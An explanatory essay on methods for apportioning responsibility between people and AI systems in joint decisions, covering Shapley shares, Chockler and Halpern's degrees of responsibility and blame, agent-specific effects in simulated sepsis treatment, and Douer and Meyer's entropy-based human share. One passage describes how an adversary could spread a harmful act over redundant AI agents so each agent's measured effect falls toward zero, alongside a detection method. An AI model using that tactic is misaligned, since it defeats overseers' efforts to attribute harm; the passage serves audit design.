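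Once someone has settled all this, the rates still have to be estimated from many proposals, since any one proposal only wins or loses. A researcher could randomly assign comparable applicants to the four arrangements and have reviewers judge the proposals without knowing which arrangement produced each one. With 200 proposals in each group and rates like those in the example, the human's 30 points would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. That is precise enough for comparing AI systems or ways of working. The estimate would describe the average applicant in the trial, but it would not show whether a particular winner had the better idea or the better draft.

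A bank is in a somewhat easier position, because it makes many similar decisions. In the earlier example, the officer judged 88 of 100 applications correctly with the AI, when the officer alone would have got 75 right and the AI alone 80. The bank could estimate these three figures from trials. It also needs a fourth, the number judged correctly with neither the officer nor the AI, which depends on what the bank chooses as their replacement. If the replacement is a coin toss that gets 50 right, the officer's Shapley share of the improvement is 43%. If it is an old lending rule that got 70 right, the officer's share is 36%.

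## Would this particular outcome have been different if the person had acted otherwise?

Success rates describe hundreds of loans or proposals, but an auditor usually has to explain a single one. Suppose a borrower has defaulted and the auditor wants to know whether the officer's approval led to the loan. Lawyers commonly begin with the but-for test, under which the approval was a cause if the bank wouldn't have made the loan without it.

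The but-for test works when one thing decided the outcome, but it fails when two things were each enough to produce it. In the earlier toy model, either a guarantor or a favourable recommendation from the AI was enough for a loan, so an applicant with both would still have got the loan if either had been missing. Neither was therefore a cause by this test, although nothing else in the model could have produced the loan.

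*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for gathering evidence about systems of many AI agents, describes how an adversary could exploit this test by spreading a harmful act over redundant agents. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each agent's measured effect falls towards zero. The design therefore also measures how much harm would disappear if all the agents were removed at once, and compares this with the effects of removing them one at a time. A large gap reveals the redundancy, but *HANSARD* cautions that the comparison doesn't measure how much harm each agent did.

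### Counting the other changes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no test with a number. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is pivotal. No single vote is pivotal in an 11–0 win, even though the votes plainly caused the victory. The paper builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which counts a vote as a cause if it would have been pivotal in some altered version of events. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. Each of the eleven votes is therefore a cause, but a weaker one than in the close election.

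The strength is the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the action pivotal. These changes must not alter the outcome while the action stands. If no set of changes would make the action pivotal, its degree is 0. A voter in the 6–5 election has a degree of 1, and a voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6.

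Now suppose that the AI and the officer each give a formal approval, and both approve a loan.

- If the bank's rules say that either approval suffices, the officer's refusal alone would have changed nothing. It would have mattered if the AI had also refused, so k = 1 and the officer's degree is 1/2. The AI's is also 1/2.
- If the bank's rules require both approvals, the officer could have stopped the loan with nothing else changed, so k = 0 and the officer's degree is 1. The AI's is also 1.

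The degrees add up to 1 in the first case, 2 in the second, and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. They don't have to add up to 1, because the formula isn't meant to divide the outcome into shares. An officer's 1/2 means that one other thing would have had to change before the officer's decision could make a difference, not that the officer determined half of the loan. Rescaling the degrees to add up to 100% would give the officer 50% in both cases and hide the fact that the officer had a veto in only one of them.

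The degree also depends on how much detail the analyst puts in the model. Suppose either approval is enough, and the bank's software releases the money as soon as the first one arrives. The AI approves at 9:00 and the officer at 9:05. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock reaches it first. In the bank case, a model that records only who approved gives each party 1/2. If the model also records whose approval released the money, the officer gets 0. The AI then gets 1 if the analyst allows a scenario in which the AI refuses, the officer approves and the software still doesn't release the money. If the analyst rules out that scenario because the software doesn't work that way, the AI gets 1/2.

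*HANSARD* uses another version of the theory, whose modified definition of causation lets the analyst hold other facts fixed as they were but not change them. Since k counts changes, it would always be 0 under this definition. *HANSARD* instead reports how many other agents the analyst had to hold fixed before the effect appeared, and presents this number as a description of the system's structure, not a degree of responsibility.

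### Responsibility and blame

A person's action can determine an outcome they had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish responsibility from blame, and define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be anyone's, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

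The same calculation works for a loan. Suppose the officer knows that the AI has approved, and thinks it 80% likely that the bank requires both approvals and 20% likely that either suffices. The officer's degree of blame for the loan is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9, whichever rule the bank actually has.

Blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is calculated from what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. A third option is to use what the doctor believes after the patient has died. Different legal theories have treated each as relevant. The same problem arises when an officer relies on an AI, because someone has to decide how much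 an officer should know about the AI's weaknesses.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgement. Papers also differ on what "could have acted otherwise" requires. *Responsibility and Blame* counts an action as a cause if it would have mattered in some altered circumstances. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) is stricter and holds a person responsible only if they had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Under this condition, both parties are responsible when the bank requires both approvals, but nobody is responsible when either suffices. The but-for test has the same problem, but the result can be defended here because neither party could have stopped the loan alone.

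Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a different method, whose numbers do add up. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12%, so the cars' choices account for the other 88 percentage points. Mu and Najib divide these with the Shapley value, which gives the first car 64 and the second 24.

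Although the two cars did exactly the same thing, the first bears more responsibility because it was better able to prevent the crash. The rule compares what each car did with the best it could have done. At a bank, this rule would assign more responsibility for a bad loan to a skilled officer than to a less skilled one who made the same mistake. That may suit an inquiry into negligence, but it is a strange way to measure who determined the decision.

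Ordinary judgements of responsibility don't follow the 1/(k + 1) formula closely either. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg find that these judgements depend on how easily someone else could have taken the person's place. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues predict them from the person's causal role and what the action suggests about their character.

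People may not apply the same test to a human and an AI. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The journeys came in pairs with identical events, but in one journey of each pair the car would have arrived on time if the human had made the other choice about who should drive. This difference affected how responsible participants held the human. A simpler model, based only on the AI's actual contribution, captured their judgements of the AI.

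### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that methods based on actual causation and the Shapley value tend to blame whoever contributed most. They instead start from the human-only baseline described earlier and also consider what the AI should have recognised about its own limits. They designed their method for systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person.

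An error is avoidable if a human working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if the human would have made the same error. The human is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI flagged the case. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for avoidable errors and for inevitable errors in cases the AI didn't flag.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin deliberately depart from the but-for test in the last rule. Flagging the case would have made no difference, because the human would also have got it wrong. They still hold the AI responsible, on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help could prevent an error. They describe this expectation as a separate probability measure, but in both case studies they use the three categories instead of putting numbers on it.

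One case study detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Type of error | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | AI and designer |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | AI and designer |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | Human |

The human is responsible for 2 of 158 errors. More than half are attributed to the AI and its designer because of the standard set for the AI, without any claim that better behaviour would have changed the diagnosis. Someone who thinks an unavoidable error is nobody's fault would accept the same counts but reject the allocation.

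A stronger image-recognition network, ResNet-18, took the place of a doctor, and a weaker network served as the AI. The researchers could easily test the counterfactual by running the stronger network on every image. A hospital would have to ask a doctor to read all the X-rays that the AI had handled alone, and the doctor's answers might vary with fatigue or the number of scans.

In the other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The joint grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. But their own definition requires comparing two ways of working. The reference grades came from human graders, so the subtraction treats the all-human system as perfect and counts every departure from it as an error. The result measures how far the joint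 grades differed from human ones, not how much GPT-4 raised the chance of a wrong grade.

### When the person and the AI take turns

The framework covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences of decisions remains future work. In longer collaborations, changing one action also changes what the person and the AI do next. If an AI had suggested a different framing for a grant proposal, the applicant would have written different paragraphs, and the AI would have responded to those.

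*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with a simulated patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A clinician either accepts the recommendation or substitutes another treatment. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

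The clinician is also a computer program. The researchers trained it on the simulator's true probabilities. They trained the AI on slightly wrong ones, which overrate antibiotics and underrate vasopressors, so that the clinician would have errors to correct. A trust setting determines how often the clinician accepts the AI's choice.

Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. We could change the recommendation to E, run the simulation forward and find that the patient would probably have lived. But E may be no better for the patient than C, and recommending it may have helped only because the clinician would have reacted by choosing something else. To find out how much of the improvement came through the clinician, the researchers compare three versions of events.

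1. The AI recommends E and everyone responds naturally. The researchers note what the clinician does in each later step.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. They note what the AI does in each later step.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its real later actions, but the clinician takes the actions noted in the first version.

The clinician's agent-specific effect is the chance of success in the third version minus the chance in the real one, which is 0 because the patient died.

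Existing methods trace an effect along chosen paths using only two versions of events, which can give misleading results. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's advice and take over whenever the patient looks critical. A different recommendation could still change what this clinician does later by changing the patient's condition. One path-based measure always gives an effect of zero here because it excludes that route. If the route is included, the measure can attribute an effect to a clinician who never overrides anything.

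In the simulations, the effect through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. At lower levels of trust it was often large. At a trust setting of 0.6, it was above 75 percentage points for close to 40% of the changes to the AI's actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 points. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the AI's treatment choice for an outcome that depended heavily on the clinician's reaction.

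### Splitting the effect of one action

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the whole effect of an action. In its main example, the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation at step 10, the patient receives antibiotics and ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. Had the clinician overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

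The first division is between the people (or programs) and the patient.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of clinician and AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation, as happened | As happened | 0% |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after the override | 82% |
| Ventilation, as happened | As they would have been after the override | about 37% |

The third row shows the effect of the later actions alone. They produce 37.4 of the 82 points (45.6%), even though the patient received the original treatment at step 10. The other 44.6 points (54.4%) come from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

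This division depends on the order in which the changes are made. It changes the later actions first and attributes the rest of the effect to the patient's condition, including any benefit that arises only when the new condition and the new actions occur together. One could instead change the treatment at step 10 and keep the later actions as they were. If that had raised the chance of success to 60% (an invented figure), the patient's condition would account for 73% of the effect and the later actions for 27%. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the separate effects of the later actions and the patient's condition need not add up to the total effect, so they measure one of the two in reverse to make them add up.

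The second division splits the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, which doesn't favour either order. The AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own later actions for 19.1%. These two figures follow from a remark in the paper about blame. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI could hardly predict how it would respond to an override. If we excuse the clinician for the AI's 26.5%, the clinician receives 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 (54.4% plus 19.1%).

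The 73.5% figure measures the effect of one choice at one step, so it can't be reported as the human share of the patient's death. In 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions, almost 15 per treatment, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Many of these were alternatives to the AI's actions. The effects of separate actions can't be treated as shares of one failure. Similarly, in a 6–5 election, switching any one of the six winning votes would have changed the result, so the effects of those votes can't be treated as shares of it.

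The method can also divide the patient's part by time step, measuring how much better we could predict that part if we knew what the patient's condition would have been at each step. In the example, knowing the condition at step 13 would remove almost all the uncertainty. This helps an investigator decide where to look, but a step could be informative even if no one did anything important there.

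A second experiment shows how someone who only gives instructions can receive no credit. A language model acted as planner, telling two programs which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one program pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner then sent that program to a different delivery point. The planner received no credit for the effect of the change, while the program received all the credit that went to agents. The planner couldn't move anything itself, so changing only its behaviour while the program repeated its recorded moves had no effect on the world.

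Many people who work with AI are in the planner's position. An applicant might read a draft, see that the aims are wrong and tell the AI to rewrite them. If only the AI's text enters the proposal, the decomposition assigns the effect of that rewrite to the AI. This is correct about who produced the final change, but it leaves out that the AI wouldn't have made the change without being told to.

The third version of events takes actions from one history and puts them into another. This is possible in the simulator because a clinician can order any of the eight treatments for any patient, but an applicant's edits to one draft often can't be applied to a different draft. If the applicant would have deleted the second paragraph of a draft about mice, there is no obvious equivalent in a draft about zebrafish. An analyst would have to describe edits more abstractly, for example as "narrowed the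 aims", and the result would depend on the description.

### Why the same data allow several answers

The 82% comes from a simulator, but even knowing all of the simulator's probabilities wouldn't determine that figure. Suppose a loan officer approves 30% of a certain kind of application when the AI recommends denial and 80% when it recommends approval. A bank could learn both rates by randomly varying the recommendations. But if the AI recommended denial on one file and the officer refused the loan, the two rates don't determine how likely the officer would have been to approve that file had the AI recommended approval.

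Both columns of this table fit the two rates. Each divides 100 files according to how the officer would have responded.

| The officer would have approved... | Steady officer | Sometimes contrary officer |
|---|---|---|
| whatever the AI recommended | 30 | 10 |
| only if the AI recommended approval | 50 | 70 |
| only if the AI recommended denial | 0 | 20 |
| in neither case | 20 | 0 |

Both officers would refuse 70 files after a recommendation to deny. The steady officer would have approved 50 of those 70 (71%) after a recommendation to approve, and the sometimes contrary officer would have approved all 70. As with the hidden causal types in the cancer example, more data of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two officers apart, because each file shows the response to only one recommendation.

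Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the ambiguity with an assumption called noise monotonicity. They represent every unrecorded influence on the officer's decision, such as mood or a remark by the applicant, as one hidden number between 0 and 1. They assume that a higher number never makes the officer less inclined to approve, whatever the AI recommends. The officer then approves when the number is above 0.7 after a recommendation to deny and above 0.2 after a recommendation to approve. This rules out the sometimes contrary officer, who in some cases would approve only if the AI recommended denial. Since the officer refused after a recommendation to deny, the number was below 0.7. If the AI had recommended approval, the officer would have approved if the number was between 0.2 and 0.7, which has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

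Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the assumption gives a unique answer when the hidden influences are independent. They also prove that a model satisfying the assumption can reproduce any set of probabilities that this kind of system could generate. The data therefore can't contradict the assumption, which means they can't support it either.

With more than two options, someone also has to put the options in order. Eight combinations of drugs and ventilation have no natural order, unlike "refuse" and "approve". In a simpler simulation with known answers, the researchers found that a wrong order could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, they tried five other random orders and reached similar conclusions. But those conclusions were about averages over thousands of actions, and an average can stay the same while the answer for one patient changes a lot.

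### Could anyone justify the assumption for a real person?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, came close to testing a related assumption on people. Their system shows a person an image and requires them to choose a label from a short list. They assume that anyone who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from a shorter one that still contained it. In a study of 194,407 choices by 2,751 participants, people were on average more accurate with shorter lists, provided the images weren't too easy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) reports the same pattern in these data.

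This average result is necessary for the assumption but doesn't establish it, because some participants might have done worse with a shorter list while more of them did better. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that no observation or experiment could validate the claim about individuals. Their evidence for it is that a method built on it performed well, and that performance declined only gradually when they simulated violations.

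Noise monotonicity is plausible for a loan officer who treats a favourable recommendation as a reason to approve and never as a reason for suspicion. But an officer who thinks the AI recommends too many loans to restaurants might look harder at a restaurant's application because the AI recommended approval, and refuse it. Interviews or repeated tests with similar files could show whether an officer tends to do this, but not what the officer would have done with one particular file.

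The other assumption, that the hidden influences at different steps are independent, seems harder to defend. A tired officer is likely to be tired for several files in a row. An applicant who has a good idea but hasn't yet typed it will carry it from one exchange with the AI to the next, and may type it later whichever draft the AI produces. An analyst who treats the exchanges as independent could credit the AI's draft with an idea the applicant already had.

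The AI's contribution is easier to test than the person's. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that replace one step in an AI agent's work and run the rest again. One of them, CausalFlow, checks whether a different step would have turned a failure into a success. Another, C3, keeps the conversation up to a certain point, samples other messages that one agent could have sent and measures what follows. A developer who has saved the state of the software can repeat this many times. A person can't be returned to the moment before they read the AI's recommendation, so what they would have done otherwise has to be estimated with a model of their behavior.

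An analyst who doesn't want to assume monotonicity can report a range instead, as Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest, although the parts of a divided effect may then not add up to the whole. For the officer above, the chance that a different recommendation would have changed the decision is between 71% and 100%, which is enough for a court that only needs to know whether a change was more likely than not. If the officer's approval rates had been 30% and 40%, the range would have been 14% to 57%. That range includes 50%, so the court's answer would depend on an assumption about the officer that no one could check.

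## How much does a person add after seeing the AI's recommendation?

A bank can't observe what an officer would have done with one file under a different recommendation, but it can check how closely the officer's decisions follow the AI's recommendations over hundreds of files. If the recommendations predict every decision, the officer seems to add nothing to them. Douer and Meyer built their responsibility quantification model on this idea. They define the human's share as the part of the uncertainty about a decision that remains once we know the AI's output:

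human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the officer's decision and Y is the AI's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of X, which we get by multiplying the probability p of each possible decision by log₂(1/p) and adding the results. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know Y.

Suppose the AI recommends approval for half of the applications and denial for the other half, and the officer follows 90% of each kind. Before we see the recommendation, approval and denial are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the decision, H(X), is 1 bit. After we see it, there is a 90% chance that the officer follows it, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits. The officer's share is therefore 47%.

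An officer who follows every recommendation scores 0%, one who follows 99% of them scores 8%, and one who ignores them and tosses a coin scores 100%. An officer who does the opposite of every recommendation also scores 0%, because the recommendations still predict every decision.

The officer who overrides 10% of the recommendations has a share as high as 47% because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare events. Using variance instead would give 36% for this officer and 4% for the one who follows 99% of the recommendations. Both methods give 0% to the officer who always follows the AI and 100% to the one who tosses a coin, but the percentages in between depend on the measure of uncertainty we choose.

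An analyst can calculate H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the combined uncertainty about the recommendation and the decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the last term as H(X). This makes no difference in the example above, where H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, but it can cause large errors in other cases. For example, an officer who approves 90% of applications without looking at the recommendation should score 100%, but the misprinted formula gives 213%.

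### What the model predicts

To predict a score before anyone has used a system, Douer and Meyer need to know how accurate the person and the system are. They measure accuracy as sensitivity, a term from signal detection theory. Readings from targets and non-targets can overlap, and sensitivity is how many standard deviations the average target reading is above the average non-target reading. A detector with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell targets from non-targets, and one with a sensitivity of 3 rarely confuses them.

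Their numerical example is the weapon system mentioned earlier, where one in five of the objects to be classified is a target. They assume that the operator and the system have independent evidence and weigh possible errors in the same way, and that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. Under these assumptions, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 100% when the system is less than a third as sensitive.

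When the operator and the AI are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor AI's advice is hardly worth following. A bank could therefore raise its officers' measured share by buying a worse AI.

The person's share also rises when they and the system's designers disagree about which errors matter most. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rises from under 10%, as reported earlier, to 40–50% if their thresholds for calling something a target differ by a factor of more than ten. For example, a loan officer who is most worried about defaults has reason to give less weight to an accurate AI if its designers set it to recommend loans freely.

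The model gives the same score whether the operator must authorise each shot or only stop the shots that shouldn't go ahead, if the operator makes the same decisions in both cases. This contradicts a common view that authorising each shot gives people much more control. However, the model doesn't account for time, and an operator with two seconds to stop a shot may not make the same decisions as one who can wait.

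### A test with factory inspectors

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students accepted or rejected items shown as rectangles. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A coloured square showed the output of an automatic classifier, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

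The heights overlapped a lot for half of the students, which gave them a sensitivity of 1, and less for the other half, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with two classifiers, one with a sensitivity of 1 that was correct on 69% of items and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 that was correct on 87%. The students judged 100 items with each classifier, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

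| Student | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Students' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Three of the four predictions were within 13 percentage points of the measured average. The exception was the less accurate students with the accurate classifier, whose share was 46% when a perfectly rational inspector's would have been 12%. Their share was higher because they overestimated their own ability, and this made the results worse. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square.

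A second experiment, with 30 new students, repeated this combination, and the students' share exceeded the prediction by nearly the same amount (43% measured, 12% predicted). The experiment also included a classifier that was equally sensitive but so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items. Students relied on this classifier much less, as the model predicts, and their share was higher (85% measured, 73% predicted).

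Across the six averages in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares rose together closely, with a correlation of 0.98. But the predictions ranged from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. The model ranked the arrangements well but greatly underestimated how often people with poor judgement would overrule a good machine.

The students rated their own contribution by answering three questions, such as whether they had relied more on the classifier than on their own ability. The four combinations ranked in the same order on these ratings as on the measured shares. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of numbers before comparing them, so the close match shows that students could tell in which combinations they had contributed more, but not that they could have named the right percentage. A further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how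 good the students thought the classifier was than on how much they had actually contributed.

### Two measures for a single decision

Because entropy needs many cases, Douer and Meyer later proposed two other measures for investigating one past event. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It uses three probability estimates, one based only on the system's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both using Bayes' rule. Then:

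human share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, own)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. The person's share is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the person's own.

Their worked example doesn't name the signal being detected, but we can take it to be a borrower who will default. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and the AI warns about 69% of these and 7% of the others. It warns about one applicant, and that warning alone puts the chance of default at 72%. What the officer learned in the meeting would alone put it at 1%. Together they put it at 8%. The officer approves the loan, and the borrower defaults.

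The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the AI's and 0.16 away from the officer's, which gives the officer 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances. This figure doesn't depend on what the officer did. An officer with the same evidence who obeyed the AI and refused the loan would also get 79%, because the formula assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly. The figure measures how much the officer's evidence was worth compared with the AI's, which an inquiry may well want to know, but the officer may have ignored either source.

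If the officer's evidence had also put the chance of default at 72%, and had been independent of the AI's, the combined estimate would be 96%, and the officer and the AI would get 50% each. If the officer had only read the same credit report as the AI, the combined estimate would stay at 72%. Both distances would then be 0, so the formula could not assign either of them a share.

The second measure is how reasonable the decision was, calculated as the exponential of the chosen action's expected payoff divided by the exponential of the best action's. In the example, a correct decision is worth 10, refusing a good borrower loses 10, and lending to a defaulter loses 20. With an 8% chance of default, the expected payoff is 7.6 for approving and −8.4 for refusing. Approving therefore scores 1 and refusing scores almost 0, so the officer acted reasonably by approving the loan, even though the borrower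 defaulted.

Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful, particularly after a loss. But the scores depend on the units the bank uses for its payoffs. If it divided all of them by ten, refusing would score 0.2 instead of almost 0, even though the loan was the same. Someone would have to justify the choice of units before an inquiry could rely on a score between 0 and 1.

### Noise counts as a contribution

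The coin-tossing officer's score of 100% points to a problem with the entropy measure. The formula counts everything the AI's output doesn't explain as the person's contribution, whether the reason is knowledge, fatigue or chance. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so whatever is left over must come from the human. Faulty software that reversed some of an officer's decisions could therefore raise the officer's score.

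Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 applications, and half of the applications deserve approval. The officers below differ in which recommendations they override.

| Officer | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 80 |
| Overrides 10 at random | 47% | about 74 |
| Overrides 10 of the AI's mistakes | 47% | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | about 50 |

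The second and third officers have the same score, although one makes the AI's decisions worse and the other corrects half of its mistakes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a measure that random overrides can't raise. They define what a person's decisions add as how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both the AI's output and those decisions than with the AI's output alone. In the table, the officer who overrides at random adds nothing, because an ideal decision-maker would disregard those overrides, and the officer who catches the AI's mistakes adds 10 correct decisions.

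Guo and colleagues tested five AI models on chest X-rays, using the results of two blood tests as the right answers, and found that radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five. People did less well at spotting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. Decisions that people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so people failed to use much of the information in those predictions. The entropy measure would count their departures from the AI's advice in their favour.

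However, Guo and colleagues measure how useful a person's judgement could be, which can differ from how much it determined the outcome. If a bank recorded its officers' opinions but always followed the AI's recommendations, the opinions could still have a high information value.

A bank could use both kinds of measure, first checking how far decisions depart from the AI's advice and then whether the departures reflect any knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a test for the second step, of whether a forecaster uses information that isn't available to an algorithm. Its case study is emergency-room doctors deciding whom to admit to hospital. People can pass this test without being more accurate than the algorithm, because they may use extra information in some cases and still make more mistakes in others.

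### Agreement counts for nothing

Like simple agreement rates, the entropy measure can't distinguish independent agreement from blind acceptance. An officer who always reaches the AI's verdict independently scores 0, and so does one who accepts it without reading it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the general problem informational overlap. A person or an AI adds little when the other has already taken the same information into account.

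The entropy formula attributes to the AI all the information that the decisions share with the recommendations. For the officer who follows 90% of recommendations, the decisions contain 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.53 bits of it are shared with the recommendations. Douer and Meyer count only the remaining 0.47 bits as the human's, even if the officer would have made the same decisions from the credit file alone.

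The formula also doesn't show who influenced whom. If the bank had trained its AI on the officer's past decisions until it could imitate the officer perfectly, the officer would score 0 for agreeing with it, even though the AI had learned its judgement from the officer.

### How many decisions it takes

The model also assumes that the person, the AI and the mix of cases stay the same over time. Suppose an officer follows every recommendation from January to June and 80% of them from July to December. The officer's share is 0 in the first half of the year and 72% in the second, an average of 36%. If the bank pools the whole year, it finds that the officer followed 90% of recommendations and reports a share of 47%. Something like this could have happened at the Zhejiang lender when management changed how it evaluated officers in mid-2024.

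Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it settles. This helps if the officer is still learning, but it leaves fewer decisions in each period. An officer who overrides one recommendation in a hundred has a true share of 8%. In a sample of 100 files, there is more than a one-in-three chance that this officer overrides none and scores 0%. Three overrides, which can also easily happen, would give a score of 19%.

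### The officer who always agrees

An officer who always follows the AI's recommendation scores 0 on the entropy measure. But if the officer has the final say, each decision is pivotal, because a refusal would have stopped the loan. Chockler and Halpern's formula therefore gives the officer a degree of responsibility of 1 for each decision.

These results are compatible because they rest on different counterfactuals. Pivotality involves changing the officer's decision while keeping the recommendation the same, and this officer could have refused any loan that the AI recommended. The entropy measure holds fixed how the officer responds to recommendations and describes how the decisions vary with the recommendations. Given how this officer responds, they would never have refused a loan that the AI recommended.

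*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real job of this kind at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. An operator who suspects this can walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside.

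Each tank runs empty almost five times a day, so 99.975% of the alerts are true. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator remembers the tank as full, the alert is 99.8% likely to be right. Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production, and pressing the button to flush one that still has milk in it costs 5,040. In that case, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for pressing the button. The best policy is to press it after every alert, and an operator who does so has a share of 0.

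The researchers then gave five people at the factory a story about an accident. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled a tank half an hour before the alert came and was out of the room when it did. The operator pressed the button and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The other four, a shift supervisor, a quality manager, a finance chief and a production worker, held the operator fully responsible. In another version, the operator checked the tank, found that the alert was right and delayed production by 15 minutes. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the loss.

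Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few to show how managers generally think. But other research also suggests that people consider what someone could have done. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a group game in which Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted participants' ratings of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did.

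The dairy supervisor also complained that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation leaves this out because it allows only pressing the button or climbing the ladder. Calling whenever the operator's memory conflicts with an alert would save an average of about 11 shekels per call, so it would be worth doing if a call cost less than that. The best policy would then depend partly on the operator's memory, and the operator's share would no longer be exactly 0.

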